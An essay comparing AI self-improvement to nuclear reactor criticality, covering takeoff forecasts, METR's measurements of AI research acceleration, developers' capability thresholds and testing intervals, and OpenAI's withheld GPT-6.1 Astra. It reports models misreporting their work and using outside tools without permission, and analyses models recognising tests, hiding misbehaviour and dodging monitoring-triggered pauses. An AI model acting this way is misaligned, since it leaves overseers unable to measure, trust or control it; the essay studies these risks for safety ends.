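Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that smooth progress is not reassuring. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they point out that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have similar main parts. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees. This is a single example, and nobody knows which change in the brain mattered most, so it can't help locate a threshold for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their case for stopping doesn't require a threshold, because they expect the same outcome if AI surpasses people gradually, only with more time to react.

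Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replies in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that experience with AI so far doesn't fit the ladder. Abilities have grown continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. If some of them tend to pursue their own aims, their failures should appear and grow more severe well before any model could kill everyone. Developers would then have many chances to learn, though he grants they could explain away every warning.

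One commenter replied that even if progress is continuous, the main difficulty remains: people must use the failures they survive to learn how to prevent one they wouldn't survive. Another described how the warnings could stop. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions once they reach some level of ability X, but can't seize control until they reach a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study misbehaving models only below X. Between X and Y, the results of misbehaviour tests would improve while the danger increased, which is worse than the steady counter readings at Vinča. Barak thinks models are unlikely to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

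The pile supports part of each argument. Its k rose continuously, so Fermi could take readings at many distances from the threshold, as Barak hopes to do with AI. But a series of worsening AI accidents would be a warning like a rising M, and developers could not extrapolate from it to predict the point where an accident becomes irreversible.

### A pile has two quantities

Critics of the comparison also object that a pile has two quantities and simple models of self-improvement have only one. In a pile, the fuel and control rods determine k, and the neutron population, N, responds. With a source that adds S neutrons per generation, the change in N from one generation to the next is

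ΔN = (k − 1)N + S

At low power, the neutron population N has no effect on the multiplication factor k. A crew can therefore take each reading on an inverse plot by holding k fixed and waiting for N to settle. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, ability determines its own growth rate, so nobody can hold the multiplication factor fixed while ability settles. Fire may be a closer comparison, because a fire produces the heat that spreads it and goes out if there is too little heat.

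At high power, a reactor's heat changes its multiplication factor, k. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Fermi avoided many such complications by running his pile at very low intensity. They write that if some unknown effect had raised k as the neutrons multiplied, the experiment could have contaminated Chicago. Self-improving AI would depend entirely on an effect of this kind, with k rising as the AI became more capable.

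Real AI research also depends on human researchers and computers, though, and a developer can hold both constant. Human researchers are a little like the neutron source. At the Raleigh Reactor, operators planned to remove the source and see whether the neutron level dropped. A developer could give an AI system a research programme, withdraw the people and see whether progress continues at the same pace.

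### The inverse of the research speed-up

The closest formal match to 1/M comes from a simple calculation of how much time AI saves. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over the tasks that used to fill a share f of them, at negligible cost. The remaining tasks take 100(1 − f) days, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

This is the formula for subcritical multiplication, with f in place of k. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any laboratory.

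| Share of research time AI takes over, f | Days left | Speed-up | Inverse speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

Inverse multiplication falls in a straight line to zero at f = 1 when plotted against f. This follows from the definition of f, so it doesn't predict when f will reach 1. To predict that, a developer has to plot inverse multiplication against something else, such as training compute or the number of models released.

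The line may then bend. If three successive models automate 50%, 80% and 90% of the work, the share left to people falls from 50% to 20% to 10%. A line through the first two points reaches zero before the third model, and a line through the last two reaches zero at the fourth. If every later model halves the share left to people, the latest line will always predict full automation one model ahead, even though the share never reaches zero.

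Even a perfect plot of this kind would predict full automation rather than self-sustaining growth. In a pile, 1/(1 − k) adds up successive generations of neutrons, each produced by the one before. The research formula has no generations, because f is just the share of tasks that are automated. At f = 1 the AI does all the research, but progress could still slow if each discovery is harder than the last.

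Nor would the speed-up really be infinite, because AI takes time to do its share. If it works 20 times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/20)

This gives about 7 at f = 0.9 and 20 at f = 1, so the inverse levels off at 0.05 and never reaches zero.

### Whether each doubling pays for the next

The outcome after full automation depends on a separate condition. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a world in which AI does all the research on AI software (including algorithms, training methods and data) while the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. It defines r as the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles.

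In the model's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues forever, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point progress becomes infinite in the model.

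Software doublings get faster only if r is greater than 1. Each time software doubles, the effort needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the AI workforce grows by a factor of 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
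|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months |

If r is 0.7, software would still improve 32-fold within a year, so a fizzle could be dangerous too. If r is 2, the formula gives infinite progress after 3.4 months. Forethought expects r to fall and the acceleration to end as software nears its physical limits, but it sees no reason to think those limits are just above human ability.

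Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure efficiency and leave out most new abilities, so Forethought guesses that r for AI software is now between 1 and 4.

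That guess comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from larger experiments. With hardware held constant, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, so it can't tell which side of the threshold r is on. By comparison, the estimate of the multiplication factor from Fermi's small test columns was off by less than half a percent.

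Better AI researchers might get around the shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Training a large model also often takes months. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, since developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run.

r does not necessarily approach 1 as AI takes over more of the work. It could be 2 today without causing an explosion, because people still do the slowest parts of the research. A developer would therefore need to forecast both when f will reach 1 and what r will be by then.

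### The time each cycle takes

Toby Ord, a philosopher, studies training delays more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time", a term borrowed partly from nuclear physics, for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. AI improves in steps, as one system helps to build the next, though most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous.

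Ord proves that with a fixed generation time, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each step adds, because only finitely many steps fit into the time and each adds a finite amount. For infinite growth by a certain date, the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years, but if they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit.

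Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing a major chip-making technology can take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably stop producing gains. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate until the loop could get no shorter, then continue as a faster exponential, and finally level off.

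Suppose that each cycle doubles ability, the first takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, ability would become infinite after four years. With it, ability grows only 64-fold in those four years, but about 4,000-fold in each year after that. Ruling out infinite growth is therefore little comfort. Ord warns that even running ordinary research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

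Generation time helps determine which kind of growth occurs in Ord's model, but it did not affect whether Chicago Pile-1 was critical. The delay of some neutrons in the pile lengthened the generation time, which slowed the growth.

Ord's argument also implies that, without strong assumptions, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out infinite growth, because the outcome depends on the whole future of the process. Growth that looks explosive, such as 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching infinity at any date. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

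### What developers believe about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is the easiest way to measure the effect, but their answers may be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

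The developers' belief would have put the reading on an inverse plot at 0.80, when the true value was 1.19. This is an early-side error, because it makes full automation look closer than it is. AI tools have improved greatly since the trial, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the result still shows that even skilled people can get the direction of the effect wrong.

METR has since tried other methods. Its *February 2026 progress report* mentions estimating the time saved by coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) through automated analysis of their transcripts. The result still depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

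The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, which makes progress easier to measure. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further gain of one percent takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time goes into ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. They made only small contributions, but the test was hard because people had already improved the program dozens of times.

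Self-reported productivity gains at Anthropic have risen quickly. According to *Wunan's Shortform*, a forum post, the company reported that its heaviest users estimated their median speed-up at 2x. A commenter doubted this, citing METR's trial. Critics also disputed a later claim of a fourfold gain in productivity. One critique, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, quotes a low-confidence guess that AI had the same effect as making each employee work 1.55 times as fast.

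METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI automated all of it.

### The 2026 measurements at Anthropic

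An outside evaluator can instead look at how fast the models themselves are improving. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

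The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

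METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8. AI's share is the hardest part to check because new methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

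Outsiders can't repeat most of the analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to METR, much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which AI hasn't sped up much, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers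 use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because her estimate is very uncertain and self-reports have been wrong before.

The inverse therefore depends heavily on which speed-up is used. The same company in the same month could have an overall speed-up of 2, which gives an inverse of 0.5, and a labour speed-up of 10, which gives 0.1. In the simple formula, an inverse of 0.1 would mean that AI was already doing 90% of the work.

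If the overall speed-up was 1 in October 2025 and 2 a year later, a straight line through the inverses reaches zero in October 2027. METR's other plausible values for the later speed-up change that date to April 2027 (for 3) or early 2030 (for 1.3). Each of these lines rests on only two points, and progress that also depends on computing power would not become infinite even if AI did all the research.

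Knowing the date of full automation would also leave r unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is some evidence for a high r, but Forethought's definition requires fixed computing power, and Anthropic's wasn't fixed during the year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

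Anthropic has set a threshold that is reached when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while the private version said the company had plausibly exceeded it. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Plausible values ranged from 1.3 to 3, so the measurements could not show which side of 2 the company was on.

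## How AI developers test for dangerous capabilities between training steps

Most capability thresholds describe in words what a model could do or help someone do, and the developer judges after testing whether a model fits the description. Anthropic's threshold for automated research does include a number, a doubling of the pace of progress. Reactor crews also measure after each step, but they use the measurement to predict where the threshold lies and choose the size of the next step, which AI developers do much less.

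### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third threshold covers models with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers automated research. Apart from the doubled pace, models also reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

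Anthropic writes that even the doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It compares the current pace of progress with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because progress might then continue at the same pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

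*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define dangerous ability in cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its threshold on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its earlier policy described the danger without setting a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, though Anthropic still tests its models for this ability.

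OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm results. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers have access to it.

### Turning the words into numbers

Anterola and colleagues propose to express such thresholds as expected harm per year. For each kind of attack they multiply three quantities:

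expected harm = N × P × h

The harm a model adds can be estimated as the difference between N × P × h with and without AI, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 5%, the total becomes $500 million, so the model adds $400 million. If restricting the model to vetted customers would prevent four fifths of that increase, it would add $80 million instead. A threshold in dollars would therefore depend on who can use the model as well as on what it can do.

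Anterola and colleagues use their own illustrative estimates for most of the inputs. Even the world's total losses from computer crime are very uncertain, at about $500 billion a year with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing instead of estimating harm.

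Other companies' thresholds are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores are based on companies' written commitments, so a company may test more carefully than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

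Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows it before training starts. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that European law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But they point out that compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve, and suggest using it only to set a minimum level of caution.

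OpenAI has since proposed a measure that does reflect better methods. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards work before going further. They would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

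perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.80, for example, is a perplexity of 2.23. Developers can already forecast loss very accurately, so they could predict before training whether a model would cross a perplexity threshold. But the proposal does not specify a threshold, and nobody knows which loss is dangerous.

### How often developers test

Anthropic's early policies came closest to the reactor rule. They called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Doubling both compute and training efficiency, for example, counts as a fourfold increase. The policies also limited the time between tests, at first to three months, to account for improvements made after training. Anthropic kept a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its models and the next capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that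 the company promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level.

In the worst case under these rules, a model would test just outside the buffer, six times below the threshold. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, when the model is only 1.5 times below it. On a logarithmic scale, that step covers log(4)/log(6), or 77%, of the remaining distance. Sandia's half-way rule would have allowed an increase by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Anthropic's step was therefore larger than Sandia's rule would allow, but it would still have ended short of the threshold if the buffer was accurate.

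In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed safety buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but extended the time limit from three months to six, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Staff now had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but gave no numerical distance.

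Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The policy doesn't include the fourfold interval or a numerical margin, and it doesn't require a forecast of a model's abilities before training.

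A calendar interval allows larger steps when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace, compute and training efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In six months it would grow threefold, within the old fourfold interval. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. METR thinks the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, so the time between reports could now cover much more progress than the old interval allowed. Testing each new release reduces this problem for public models, but not for models that stay inside the company.

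OpenAI has moved towards checks before training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, adds that somebody outside the training team writes a report on any weaknesses in the safety argument, and that each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Before a run starts, the argument has to rely partly on a prediction, because the resulting model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI could make that prediction testable by registering the expected scores on dangerous-capability tests, as it once did for GPT-4's coding scores.

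### A tool worth more than the margin

A margin measured in compute can disappear without any new training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys improvements such as web browsing, better prompts and programs that let a model work through a task in stages. It converts each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the gains were greater than 5 on the relevant test, and some were greater than 20. Adding an improvement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

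Those figures come from models that are now old, and an improvement that helps greatly with one task may do nothing for another. But a factor of 5 exceeds a margin sized for a fourfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer tests a model and correctly concludes that a similar one with four times the compute would be dangerous. The half-way rule on a logarithmic scale allows the developer to double the compute. The table shows what happens if it does so and someone invents a tool worth a factor of 5.

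| Next step | Effective compute, relative to the tested model | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Double the compute, no new tool | 2 | Half of the threshold level |
| Same model, new tool | 5 | 1.25 times the threshold level |
| Double the compute, new tool | 10 | 2.5 times the threshold level |

In the second row the developer has trained nothing, so the point on a plot of ability against training compute would not move along the horizontal axis. The polyethylene ball at Chelyabinsk-70 had the same effect, because it changed an assembly the two men thought they knew.

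A better training method is easier to detect than a better tool because it lowers the loss, so a developer who tracks effective compute will see the model reach the next test sooner. Since a better tool doesn't change the loss, the developer has to repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the tool attached to detect its effect. The time limit in Anthropic's early policies was meant to prompt this retesting. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should also keep checking their safeguards after release, because better tools can make an unchanged model riskier.

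Once people can download a model, its developer can't know which tools they use with it. Toh and Jain add that testing the original model provides little information about modified copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

### What makes a test read low

Weak elicitation is the simplest cause. In the example above, if poor prompts made the model perform only as well as a well-prompted model with a third of the compute, the true margin would be 1.3 instead of 4. Doubling the compute would then take the next model past the threshold, even though the developer had followed the half-way rule.

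Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expected from real attackers, because specific methods go out of date. The new requirement reflects the real risk better but is harder to check, since attackers have months to improve their methods after testing ends. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task before testing it partly makes up for that extra time.

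A test can also leave out the ability that matters. Even thorough testing for help with biological weapons doesn't show whether a model will deceive its users. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Anthropic no longer relies on tests fixed in advance, and one reason it gave is that they could miss emerging risks.

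The most troubling cause is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". According to 卜's summary, OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether models in training do this. Stelling and colleagues also list a model hiding dangerous abilities as one way AI could undermine risk management.

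A simple calculation shows how this could hide a trend. If a model misbehaves at a true rate r in ordinary use, recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those, then

measured rate = r(1 − q)

The three models below are imaginary.

| Model | True rate of misbehaviour | Share of tests recognised | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8% | 90% | 0.8% |

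Misbehaviour doubles with each model, but the measured rate stays level and then halves. The factor (1 − q) has the same role as detector efficiency in a reactor. Physicists can calculate detector efficiency and correct the reading, but developers have no way to do this for (1 − q). A model that recognises tests might also conceal that it does. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use, for instance by replaying real conversations, but OpenAI's low forecast for calculator hacking shows how hard that is.

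### GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI twice found a serious problem in a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for computer attacks. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

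Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes Astra as more capable than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The article also describes it as more prone than its predecessor to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

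Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry, so another case was not very surprising. But those reports gave no reason to expect trouble from this model in particular, or to expect it to be less honest than the one before. OpenAI's own warning in August concerned a different danger. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by referring to tests of the model and did not mention any forecast of how it would behave.

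The forecasting methods in earlier sections would have been little help before training. Loss doesn't measure honesty, and OpenAI can't replay old conversations until it has a new model to write the replies. Until then, the obvious forecast is that the new model will misbehave about as often as the last one. That forecast would have been too low here, because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessor.

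Capability thresholds would not have caught the problem either, because they limit what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed on what it tended to do. Greater ability made this tendency more serious, since a model that works longer without supervision has more chances to exceed its instructions.

### Whether testing before release is enough

Developers can cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a success, because OpenAI tested the finished model, found the problem and kept the model from the public. Testing the finished model is a reasonable approach to many kinds of misuse, because outsiders need access to the model to cause the harm. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the biological danger it was guarding against came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from theft of the model. Tests also give better readings on a finished model than on a half-trained one,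 which may lack abilities that later training will add. Testing more often can also lower the quality of the tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

Anthropic also argues that if one company paused between steps while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic therefore promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument has some force, but any company that expects its rivals to continue can make it.

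Testing a model just before release cannot prevent harm that begins earlier. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. A model can also do damage while employees use it, and Anthropic's policy says its sabotage threshold is most likely to apply first to models used heavily inside AI companies. Such a model could influence how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, nearly all of that danger comes from internal use, and a test just before release would come after months of such use.

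OpenAI's Critical level already reflects this by requiring safeguards during development. Jain made a similar point when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, saying she wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Reactor crews have the same problem, because they can measure a new arrangement only after they have made it. They keep their distance, which protected the crew at Livermore. An AI developer can do the equivalent by treating each new model as dangerous from the start of training, limiting what it can reach, and relaxing the limits only as test results come in. OpenAI's guidelines partly follow this approach. They call for several layers of security around training environments, and for training to pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a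 high-priority alert. The pause works only if the monitoring system raises the alert, so a model that has learned to recognise tests might also avoid the pause by learning what the monitors look for.
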